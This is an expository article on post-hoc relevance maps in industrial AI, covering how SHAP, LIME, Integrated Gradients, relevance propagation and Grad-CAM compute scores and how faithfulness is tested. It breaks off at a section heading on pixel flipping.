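# Post-hoc relevance explanations in safety-critical industrial models: testing their faithfulness and their value as evidence

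## What a relevance map shows and what it is used to prove

A relevance map scores each part of an input, such as a photograph or a day of vibration readings, by its estimated contribution to one output of a trained model. It is also called an attribution map or saliency map, and usually a heatmap when the scores appear as colours over an image. Engineers use these maps to check automatic inspection, trace machine faults and examine forecasts of wear, and they often present a sensible-looking map as a reason to trust the model.

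An inspection station on a production line might photograph each metal bracket, use a classifier to mark one as defective, and display a heatmap that highlights a scratch. The heatmap alone does not establish that the model found the scratch, that it rejected the bracket because of the scratch, that it will catch the next scratched bracket, or that the station can run without a second inspector, though an engineer may be tempted to conclude all of this. Separate software drew the heatmap after the classifier had finished, and it can highlight a scratch just because a scratch is a sharp edge. The heatmap also covers only one photograph, which is too little to support conclusions about every bracket that will pass the camera.

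The classifier is a trained model, so it learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs, "defective" or "sound", agree with the labels that people gave to a large set of example photographs. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic and have millions of weights. Nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading those weights. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to supply that reason with an extra calculation, run after training on a model that was not built to explain itself. A relevance map is one product of such a calculation.

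Training adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs match the labels, using whatever features achieve this. Such a feature may be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. For example, if workers circled every scratch in chalk before photographing the defective brackets, a network could learn to detect chalk. It would score well on other photographs from the same batch but accept scratched brackets on the production line, where nobody circles the scratches. A blurry heatmap would not reveal the problem, because it would highlight the same area for the chalk circle as for the scratch inside it. In safety-critical uses, where a wrong output can injure people or destroy equipment, engineers need to discover such a shortcut before the model goes into service.

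### Where industry uses the maps

In visual inspection, a model classifies product images as good or defective, and the map marks the pixels behind each classification. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025) covers 75 studies of this kind from industry and medicine. According to *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026), researchers on surface defects have used heatmaps to check that a classifier's results are reasonable and as approximate labels for training further models to outline defects. Errors in heatmaps used as labels carry over to the models trained on them.

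Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, distinguish fault diagnosis, which identifies the cause of a fault in a machine, from anomaly detection, which only decides whether there is a fault. In fault diagnosis, the map ranks sensors or process variables, usually by SHAP or LIME, the two most common scoring methods in the field according to *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026). Remaining-life prediction estimates how many hours or cycles a part has left before it fails, and the map scores both sensors and moments in time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, study such maps on NASA's simulated jet-engine data. Around industrial robots, models detect people in camera images so that the robot can slow or stop, and a map could show that a detector responds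 to high-visibility vests instead of bodies.

A post-hoc relevance map leaves a model's weights unchanged, so producing one does not make the model more reliable. The map can help someone find and repair a flaw, but only if it describes the model accurately. The survey *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, by Moosavi, Farajzadeh-Zanjani and colleagues, gives explanation techniques "a pivotal role in enhancing the trustworthiness and reliability" of industrial systems. Taken literally, that claim cannot be true of post-hoc maps.

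### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier authors had often merged. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Both terms predate the paper and come from research on language processing, but the argument for measuring the two qualities separately applies to factories with little change. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

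Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measuring faithfulness should not involve human judgment. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched it would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people, because a wrong decision needs explaining as much as a right one, and a faithful explanation of a wrong decision will often look wrong. Even a precise score for how far a heatmap overlaps an inspector's outline of the scratch therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

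This definition is hard to apply because nobody can look up a network's true reasoning process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and for that reason *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. A workable definition has to name an experiment. The workshop talk *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations* counts a map as faithful if a feature's score indicates how much the output changes when that feature is removed. For industrial purposes, faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses, judged by making specified changes to the model's input.

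Relevance maps rely on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify without endorsing, that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This assumption can easily fail for industrial machines. A model might raise an alarm when two bearing temperatures drift apart, although neither temperature means anything alone. A map with one score per sensor cannot show that the alarm depended on the difference between them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task and range of inputs.

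### A convincing map and an untidy one

A relevance map can look convincing and still miss what the model uses. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained several networks to sort wafer maps into nine classes, such as scratch, edge ring and central cluster. A wafer map is a grid showing which chips on a silicon wafer passed and which failed. When laid over the wafer maps, one network's heatmaps appeared to vary with the type of defect, but most of that variation came from the wafer image showing through the colour. With the wafer image removed, the heatmaps showed a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. A second network was equally accurate, at about 90% averaged over the classes, but its heatmaps had a blob in a different corner.

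The scores in both sets of heatmaps had almost no correlation with the positions of the failed chips. This does not prove the heatmaps unfaithful, because a network might be using something other than the defect. Jia and colleagues found stronger evidence by setting pixels to zero in the order given by this family of heatmaps. The networks' average confidence in their answers over the whole process was between 0.43 and 0.53, compared with about 0.1 when the order came from a different method, which probes the same networks with random masks. The networks therefore depended on pixels that the heatmaps had ranked low.

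Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, describe the reverse case. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their model judged product photographs by their pixel-by-pixel distance from stored images of defect-free products. It did very well on five product types. The relevance maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, but a good deal of relevance was scattered over empty background, which a reader could easily have blamed on a noisy explanation method. Kauffmann and colleagues broke the scores down by spatial frequency and traced the scatter to very fine image detail unrelated to defects.

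That finding implied that if the model relied on fine detail, it should get worse when the detail disappeared. To test this, the researchers switched the software that shrinks the photographs to a version that smooths them properly, which, if anything, improves the images. The share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Ordinary test scores had not revealed this weakness, and a tidier map would not have revealed it either. The problem also extends beyond this model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every anomaly detector it studied was right for the wrong reasons in at least some cases.

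### Four claims that "trust" runs together

Someone who says that a heatmap makes a model trustworthy may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The map looks right | The judgement of people who know the part or machine |
| The map matches the model | Experiments on the model: change its inputs or weights, then compare the changes in output and map |
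| The model is right about the world | Labelled test data from the conditions of use, physical knowledge, measurements on the machine |
| The system is safe enough to use | Analysis of hazards, error rates and what happens after an error, including the people and equipment around the model |

The easiest mistake to make with a relevance map is to assume that it matches the model because it looks right. For the three test engines nearest to failure, Nguyen and colleagues found relevance concentrated on pressure and exhaust-temperature readings linked to the high-pressure compressor, the part that fails in that simulation. A maintenance engineer would find this map plausible, but the researchers do not count it as evidence and ask for a removal test alongside it. If removing the fifth of the inputs ranked most relevant barely changes the forecast, they do not accept the map as a diagnosis.

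A relevance map that matches the model does not show that the model is right. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show that the model reaches its outputs by the same process that produces the outcomes in nature. Accuracy compares the model's outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither tests how the phenomenon works. They accept that a good record is enough to justify believing a prediction, but not a claim about mechanism, which needs independent theory or an intervention on the real system.

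Their argument is about science, but it matters most in fault diagnosis. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring* says earlier work used SHAP-type scores to identify the process variables "most responsible for detected anomalies", which could mean responsible for the model's alarm or for the fault in the plant. If a failing bearing heats the coolant and the model raises its alarm on coolant temperature, a faithful map will point to the coolant, and a technician who reads the map as a diagnosis may replace the wrong part. A reliable model that detects faults through indirect signs is good enough for an inspector who only has to sort good parts from bad, but not for someone who has to decide what to repair.

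Good predictions do not show that a model's explanations are faithful either. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a reliable model and a compromised one can have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence, yet differ by any amount in the fidelity of their explanations and in their behaviour once conditions change.

Safety depends on more than the model. A person detector may be right in almost every frame, but the robot cell is still dangerous if the arm takes too long to stop, or if a dirty lens produces the same output as an empty floor. A relevance map does not show the arm's stopping distance. Nguyen and colleagues state that their engine study does not certify any model for use in flight.

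Trust is also an attitude, which researchers can measure by asking people. Among the papers that Cummins and colleagues surveyed, one was unusual in doing so: 80% of its respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted a fault-prediction system for water pumps. This result describes the respondents' attitude. Evidence justifies trust only where someone's reliance on a system matches what tests have shown about it under the conditions of use. Users' performance could also improve without the explanations being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to rely on it and do better work, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

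### How often industrial papers measure faithfulness

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Additive Manufacturing*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of industrial 3D printing and found that only eight (21%) reported any numerical measure of explanation quality. Such measures include stability as well as faithfulness, so the share that tested faithfulness may be lower. The reviewers add that researchers may be choosing methods by popularity; 22 of the 38 studies used SHAP.

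Predictive maintenance has the same imbalance. Cummins and colleagues reviewed 102 papers and found more than ten measures of model performance, but much less attention to evaluating the explanations. During screening, they had excluded another 34 papers that mentioned an explanation method but showed no output from it. For visual inspection, Jia and colleagues judge, without giving a count, that papers overwhelmingly show that a heatmap covers the right region but do not test whether those pixels drive the prediction. All these reviews cover published research, and manufacturers may check explanations more or less thoroughly in their own plants.

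Explainability research outside industry is not much stricter. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers test explanations on people. It also cites an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. The two figures for user tests differ widely, partly because the samples differ, and user tests measure plausibility or usefulness rather than faithfulness. *Position* (2026) includes a survey of 617 papers that is more relevant to faithfulness. Of those papers, 77% proposed a new explanation method, and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

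## How relevance scores are computed

Every formula for computing a relevance map implies a definition of relevance, even when the papers that use it never state one. These definitions differ so much that one correctly implemented method can give a sensor the highest score while another gives it zero.

For example, suppose an alarm reads two thermometers on the same bearing, x₁ and x₂, in degrees above normal, and outputs the higher reading, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). With readings of 3 and 2, the output is 3. Most methods explain the difference between this output and the output at a baseline, a reference input that the engineer chooses. Here the baseline is (0, 0), a bearing at its normal temperature, where the alarm outputs 0. A relevance map for this alarm has two scores, one per thermometer.

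### Removing inputs and watching the output

Occlusion is the simplest method. Software sets one input to its baseline value, runs the model again and records the fall in the output:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by its baseline value)

At (3, 2), setting x₁ to 0 leaves a highest reading of 2, so the output falls by 1. Setting x₂ to 0 doesn't change the output, so the scores are (1, 0). For photographs, the software usually covers a patch of pixels at a time, because a single pixel rarely changes the output.

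When both thermometers read 3, removing either reading leaves the output at 3, so occlusion gives (0, 0). But removing both takes the output from 3 to 0. This situation is common in safety engineering because designers install duplicate sensors on purpose. Someone who took the two zeros to mean that neither thermometer matters could disconnect both and disable the alarm.

Shapley values avoid this trap by removing inputs in every possible combination. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a relevance map the inputs are the players. They join one at a time, in some order, and each earns the amount by which the output changes when it joins. Its score is its average earnings over all orders:

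φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs are put in random order.

Two thermometers can join in only two orders. At (3, 2), if x₁ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and x₁ then adds 1. The average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for x₁ and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for x₂, so the scores are (2, 1). At (3, 3), whichever thermometer joins first adds 3 and the other adds 0, so the scores are (1.5, 1.5).

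In both cases the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. This property is called completeness, and occlusion lacks it. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies completeness and three other conditions: interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores are linear. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

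A reader still cannot tell from equal scores of 1.5 that either thermometer alone would have been enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an extension, the Shapley–Taylor index, that also scores pairs. At (3, 3) it gives 3 to each thermometer and −3 to the pair. The negative score shows that the two thermometers duplicate each other.

The exact formula requires the model's output for every subset of its d inputs, 2ᵈ in all. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, which is roughly the practical limit, and 52 inputs have about 4.5 quadrillion. SHAP is a family of faster methods. KernelSHAP works with any model. It runs the model on a sample of the subsets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. TreeSHAP works only with models made of decision trees, whose structure lets it compute the scores exactly in reasonable time.

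All versions need a rule for treating a reading as absent. The software can replace the reading with values from other records or estimate it from the remaining readings. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two rules agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, unlike the readings of two thermometers on one bearing. TreeSHAP offers both rules, so two engineers can run it on the same model and get different maps. *VARSHAP* (2025) adds that drawing replacements from the entire dataset makes a score depend on the model's behaviour far from the case being explained.

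LIME computes scores only from the model's behaviour near one input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) describes the steps. The software creates random variations of the input, runs the model on each, and weights each by exp(−distance²/σ²), so that nearer ones count more. It then fits a linear formula to the results, and the coefficients are the scores. At (3, 2), if σ is small enough that x₁ is higher in nearly all the variations with significant weight, LIME gives about (1, 0). Occlusion gave the same numbers, but LIME's are slopes, so the 1 means that the output rises by one degree for each degree added to x₁. With a larger σ, variations in which x₂ is higher also affect the fit, and x₂ gets a positive score.

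RISE hides a random selection of an image's regions, records the model's confidence, repeats this thousands of times, and scores each pixel by the average confidence over the masks that left it visible. The alarm has only four possible masks. At (3, 2), the output is 3 with both thermometers visible, 3 with only x₁, 2 with only x₂, and 0 with neither. Averaging over the masks that leave each thermometer visible gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 2.5. Part of x₂'s score comes from x₁ being visible at the same time, so RISE scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

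### Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the set of slopes of the output with respect to each input. Neural-network software computes all the slopes together in one backward pass, which runs from the output to the inputs and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The gradient of the alarm at (3, 2) is (1, 0). Gradients alone fail as relevance scores when an output has reached its ceiling. If this alarm could not go above 2.5, both slopes at (3, 2) would be zero, even though the readings had pushed the alarm to that limit.

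Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by collecting slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) approximates the integral with an average over m equally spaced points, so a map requires m gradient calculations. Integrated Gradients is complete, so if the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x′), the engineer knows that m is too small.

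For the alarm at (3, 2), the points on the line are (3t, 2t). x₁ is higher than x₂ at every point after the start, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for x₁ and 2 × 0 = 0 for x₂.

At (3, 3) the two readings are equal all along the line, and the maximum has no defined slope where its inputs are equal. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the guarantees for such methods assume a continuous gradient, which networks with maximum functions may lack. Software chooses a slope by convention, so the result might be (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1.5, 1.5). Just off the tie the scores are well defined but very unstable, since readings of 3.001 and 3 give all the relevance to x₁, while 3 and 3.001 give it all to x₂.

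Integrated Gradients scores depend on the baseline as well as the input. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. A change of units can also change the baseline unnoticed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change the scores if the baseline remains the same physical temperature. If an engineer leaves the baseline at 0 in both versions, it moves from 0 °F to 0 °C, a difference of almost 18 °C.

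### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes how to divide a model's output among the neurons of the layer before, then divide each neuron's share in the same way until the shares reach the pixels. The shares must add up to the same total at every layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it.

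Conservation does not settle how to divide the total. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, so that no pixel could ever count as evidence against a defect. The rule they recommend instead divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed when the network computed its output. With a small stabilising constant ε, it becomes the epsilon rule:

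Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has already received, aᵢ is the activity of a neuron i that feeds it, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero, and ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large. However, ε and the constant (bias) terms absorb some relevance, so the final scores only approximately add up to the output. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets ε to 0.001. Producing the whole map takes one forward run and, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes, a single backward pass, so the method needs far less computation than sampling.

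Applying the rule to the alarm requires writing the alarm as a network. One such network has two neurons that pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. Neuron A computes x₁ − x₂, neuron B passes on x₂, and the output is A + B. At (3, 2), the output is 3, which the rule divides into a relevance of 1 for A and 2 for B. Inputs x₁ and x₂ contribute +3 and −2 to A, so with a negligible ε the rule assigns 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. It assigns B's relevance of 2 to x₂. The totals are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, the same as for Integrated Gradients.

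Bach and colleagues also propose the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions. Neuron A then returns all its relevance, 1, to x₁, and B returns 2 to x₂, so the scores are (1, 2). The cooler thermometer now has the higher score, although the alarm outputs the hotter one's reading.

Swapping the roles of x₁ and x₂ in the network produces a second alarm with the same output for every pair of positive readings, but the same alpha-beta rule gives it scores of (3, 0). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats such a difference as a defect and requires that networks computing the same function receive the same scores. One could reply that relevance propagation describes the calculation inside a particular network, and the two calculations do differ, but the difference is a nuisance for an engineer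 who cares what the alarm does. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists several more rules, and the choice of rule affects the map, including how much, if at all, the map depends on the learned weights.

### Grad-CAM and attention rollout

Many image networks end in a stack of small grids, each recording where in the photograph one learned feature appears. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from these grids rather than from the pixels. For a class score y, such as "scratch", and grids A₁, A₂ and so on, it computes

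map = max(0, Σₖ gₖAₖ), where gₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the cells of grid k

A feature that raises the class score gets a positive gₖ, and the map is bright where such features are present. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, which can make it look more precise than it is. In one of the networks that Jia and colleagues tested on wafer maps of 64 × 64 pixels, the last grid had 2 × 2 cells, so the whole heatmap was a smooth blend of four numbers. Grad-CAM is also incomplete, since its values do not add up to any quantity in the model, and it discards everything that counts against the class.

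Some newer image networks, called vision transformers, cut the picture into patches. At each layer, every patch updates its contents by mixing in information from the others, and a table of attention weights sets the proportions. Attention rollout multiplies these tables together to estimate how much of each patch has reached the place where the network reads off its answer:

rollout = Ãₗ × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, with Ã = ½(A + I) for each layer

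Attention rollout multiplies together one matrix per layer. Each matrix is the sum of A, the layer's attention table averaged over its parallel attention heads, and the identity matrix I, which accounts for the information each patch keeps. Jia and colleagues, whose transformer had 256 patches and 12 layers, acknowledge that the network does not perform this multiplication when it classifies a wafer. Rollout traces the routes that information could have taken through the network, but it does not show how the network used that information. It also doesn't use the class score, so its map for "scratch" is identical to its map for "edge ring" on the same wafer.

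### Why correct methods disagree

| Method | What goes in, besides the input | Cost of one map | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Model outputs, a replacement value | One run per input or patch | How far does the output fall if this input alone goes? |
| Shapley values | Model outputs, a rule for absent inputs | 2ᵈ subsets exactly, far fewer by sampling | How much does this input add, averaged over all orders of joining? |
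| LIME | Model outputs, a neighbourhood width | Often hundreds or thousands of runs | What is the slope of the best linear fit nearby? |
| RISE | Model outputs, random masks | Thousands of runs | How high is the output, on average, when this pixel is visible? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, a baseline | m gradient calculations | How much of the change from the baseline builds up through this input on a straight line? |
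| Relevance propagation | Weights and activities of all neurons, a rule | One forward run, one backward pass | How much of the output does the rule trace back to this input? |
| Grad-CAM | The last image grids and their gradients | One forward run, one backward pass | Where are the features that raise this class score? |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One forward run | From which patches could information have reached the answer? |

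For the alarm at (3, 2), occlusion gives (1, 0), Shapley values give (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0). All three results are correct. Occlusion is the right choice for an engineer who wants to know what happens if thermometer 1 fails, because the output would fall by one degree. It does not explain how the output rose from 0 to 3. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide that rise between the two thermometers.

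Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation are both complete and linear, but they give different scores because they take different routes from the baseline to the input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restates a theorem that a method must be an average over such routes if it is complete and linear, gives zero to unused inputs and depends only on the function. Integrated Gradients raises both readings together in proportion. Thermometer 1 has the higher reading throughout, so it receives credit for the entire rise. The Shapley calculation averages two routes that change one reading at a time. On one, x₁ rises to 3 before x₂ changes. On the other, x₂ rises to 2 first, and x₁ receives credit only for the last degree.

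The theorem does not single out one route as correct. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averages over several routes, such as Shapley's, can do so too. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different route. Correct methods can disagree because they measure different things, so a mismatch between two maps is not in itself evidence that either is unfaithful. A map is therefore close to uninterpretable without its method, baseline and settings.

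### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

People who read a relevance map often want to know what the model would do if the input were slightly different, but none of these scores directly measures this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting it.

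A relevance score that satisfies completeness does not show whether a small change in the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose two alarms each read only a bearing's temperature, and both output 0 at a baseline of 20 °C and 3 at the current 80 °C. The first alarm's output rises steadily with temperature, while the second's peaks at 75 °C and is already falling at 80 °C. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline, so the temperature's score is f(80) − f(20) = 3 for both alarms. But cooling the bearing by two degrees would lower the first alarm's output and raise the second's.

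Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. If a model is a sum of functions, each of a different input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values score each function as if it were the whole model. Replacing a steady function with a peaked one can therefore leave every score unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of statistical tests. An engineer might use the map to decide whether the output rises or falls with some input. The engineer's decision rule is scored by adding its probability of being correct when the output rises to its probability of being correct when the output falls. Tossing a coin scores 1, even if the coin is biased. Under the theorem, no decision rule based on a complete and linear map can score more than 1 in the worst case over the models under consideration.

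Two assumptions are necessary. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because they have the same slope everywhere and it can be read from the score. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the engineer is asking about, because otherwise the score would itself measure local behaviour.

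The result applies to the search for shortcuts. If an output rises as an input leaves its baseline and then returns to its starting value, a one-input map shows zero, however strongly the model depends on that input near its current value. A zero on the map is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores a feature. The result also applies to recourse, the search for a change that would alter the decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) had earlier proved a different limit on recourse. For some models, no method can always point to an effective change and also vary smoothly with the input.

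Running the model directly avoids these problems. To learn what the alarm does at 78 °C, an engineer can run it at 78 °C and get the information that the score discarded. For a question about a whole range of conditions, the engineer can run the model at random points within it. If the model misbehaves in 1% of the range, 300 random runs have only about a 5% chance of all missing the problem (0.99³⁰⁰). Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined the task, repeated runs of this kind can outperform much more complicated attribution methods. However, finding a fault that occupies a millionth of the range with the same confidence takes about three million runs. Someone also has to think of the question first, and a relevance map can still help with that.

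These worst-case theorems show that relevance scores can mislead, but not how often they do so for ordinary trained networks. Peaked responses are not unusual, however. A model trained to recognise one particular fault may well respond most strongly at an intermediate temperature. An engineer who does not already know the shape of the response cannot tell from the score whether it is misleading.

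Another reply is that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were only ever meant to divide up a difference in output, and they do this correctly. That is consistent with the theorems, but the inference that readers draw from the scores still fails. Sarpong and Commey, for example, wrongly describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions together, when these methods do satisfy completeness and linearity.

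Researchers have also tried giving up completeness, linearity or both. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a method deliberately designed to have neither property, partly because of the theorems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness too restrictive and keeps only linearity. The proof of failure no longer applies to a method that drops either property, but this doesn't prove that the method succeeds. For example, occlusion is incomplete, yet with the 20 °C baseline it also gives a score of 3 to both the steady alarm and the peaked one. The plain gradient distinguishes them because it is the slope at the input, but it is reliable only for very small changes.

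### From a simulated chemical plant to current practice

Researchers began using relevance propagation to monitor chemical processes around 2019. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, applied it to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant used to compare fault detectors since the 1990s. The simulation has 52 variables, including flows, pressures and temperatures, and 20 fault types, of which they used 17. They trained a network to tell normal from faulty operation, computed relevance scores with the epsilon rule, and averaged each input's scores over the correctly classified samples. They then dropped the inputs whose average fell below a threshold, initially 1% of the highest average, and retrained the network.

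Two rounds of this pruning cut the inputs from 52 to 24 and raised test accuracy from 91.55% to 93.23%. Adding readings from the two previous time steps and pruning further raised it to 96.43%. For the harder task of naming the fault, with ten previous time steps included, pruning from 363 inputs to 235 raised accuracy from 83.08% to 88.41%.

These gains show that the network did not need the discarded inputs. They are weak evidence that the scores were faithful, because the researchers also changed the network's layer sizes between rounds and report no comparison with inputs dropped at random. The paper's equations compute relevance on the training data, but its step-by-step procedure computes it on the test data. If the test data helped to select the inputs, the reported accuracy is probably too high.

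Agarwal and colleagues also used the scores to look for root causes. After a sudden change in the ratio of two reactants, the variables with high scores departed from their normal values. This confirms that the variables responded to the fault but, as with the overheated coolant, not that they caused it. A variable can even have a high score without any statistical link to the fault. For example, a model might subtract the air temperature from a bearing's temperature to correct for hot weather. Air temperature alone predicts nothing about the bearing, but the model uses it, so a faithful map has to give it a score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that give such variables a score.

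In 2025 and 2026, the usual choice for sensor readings is SHAP or LIME rather than relevance propagation, and Grad-CAM is common for images. Jia and colleagues describe one recent wafer classifier presented with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps, and another with Grad-CAM and LIME. They themselves use RISE offline to check faster methods.

Researchers are still developing relevance propagation, partly because the original rules don't work properly for transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that the attention weights and the factors that rescale each patch's contents both depend on the input in ways that violate conservation. Some newer rules treat these quantities as constants during propagation, while others also propagate relevance through the attention calculation. Treating attention as constant restores conservation, but the resulting map doesn't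 show why the network attended to particular patches.

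## Deletion and insertion tests

A relevance map implies something that an engineer can test: changing the highest-scoring inputs should change the model's output more than changing any others. A deletion test makes those changes and records what happens. Jia and colleagues ran one on their wafer classifiers when they set pixels to zero in the order of the heatmap scores. The procedure has five steps:

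1. Run the model on the original input and record the output.
2. Sort the inputs by relevance score, highest first.
3. Replace the next few inputs on the list with a fill, a value such as zero that stands for "absent", and run the model again.
4. Repeat until only fill is left.
5. Plot the output against the fraction of inputs removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If the map has found the inputs that matter, the output collapses early and the area is small. With outputs y₀, y₁, …, yₙ over n equal steps, the area as a share of the original output is

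area = (y₀/2 + y₁ + … + yₙ₋₁ + yₙ/2) / (n × y₀)

Removing 1% of a photograph's pixels at a time takes 101 runs of the model. The insertion test instead starts from an input made entirely of fill and restores the original values, highest-scoring first, so a good map gives a large area under the curve.

The model f = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has all four inputs at 1 and a fill value of 0. Its output is 10, and x₁ matters most.

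| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ (correct) | 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.325 |
| x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁ (reversed) | 10, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 0.675 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The random average is exactly 0.5 because the areas for any order and its reverse add up to 1. Inserting the inputs in the correct order gives outputs of 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10, for an area of 0.675. This is 1 minus the deletion area of 0.325, so the insertion test adds no information for this model. It can add information only when inputs interact or the two tests use different fills.

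For a classifier, the software sorts inputs by signed score, because removing an input that counts against a class raises the output. A forecast of remaining life has no such direction, so researchers usually sort by the absolute size of the score and record the absolute change in the forecast. A large change then counts in the explanation's favor. One weakness is that the effects of removing two readings can cancel out if they push the forecast in opposite directions.

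### From pixel flipping to RISE

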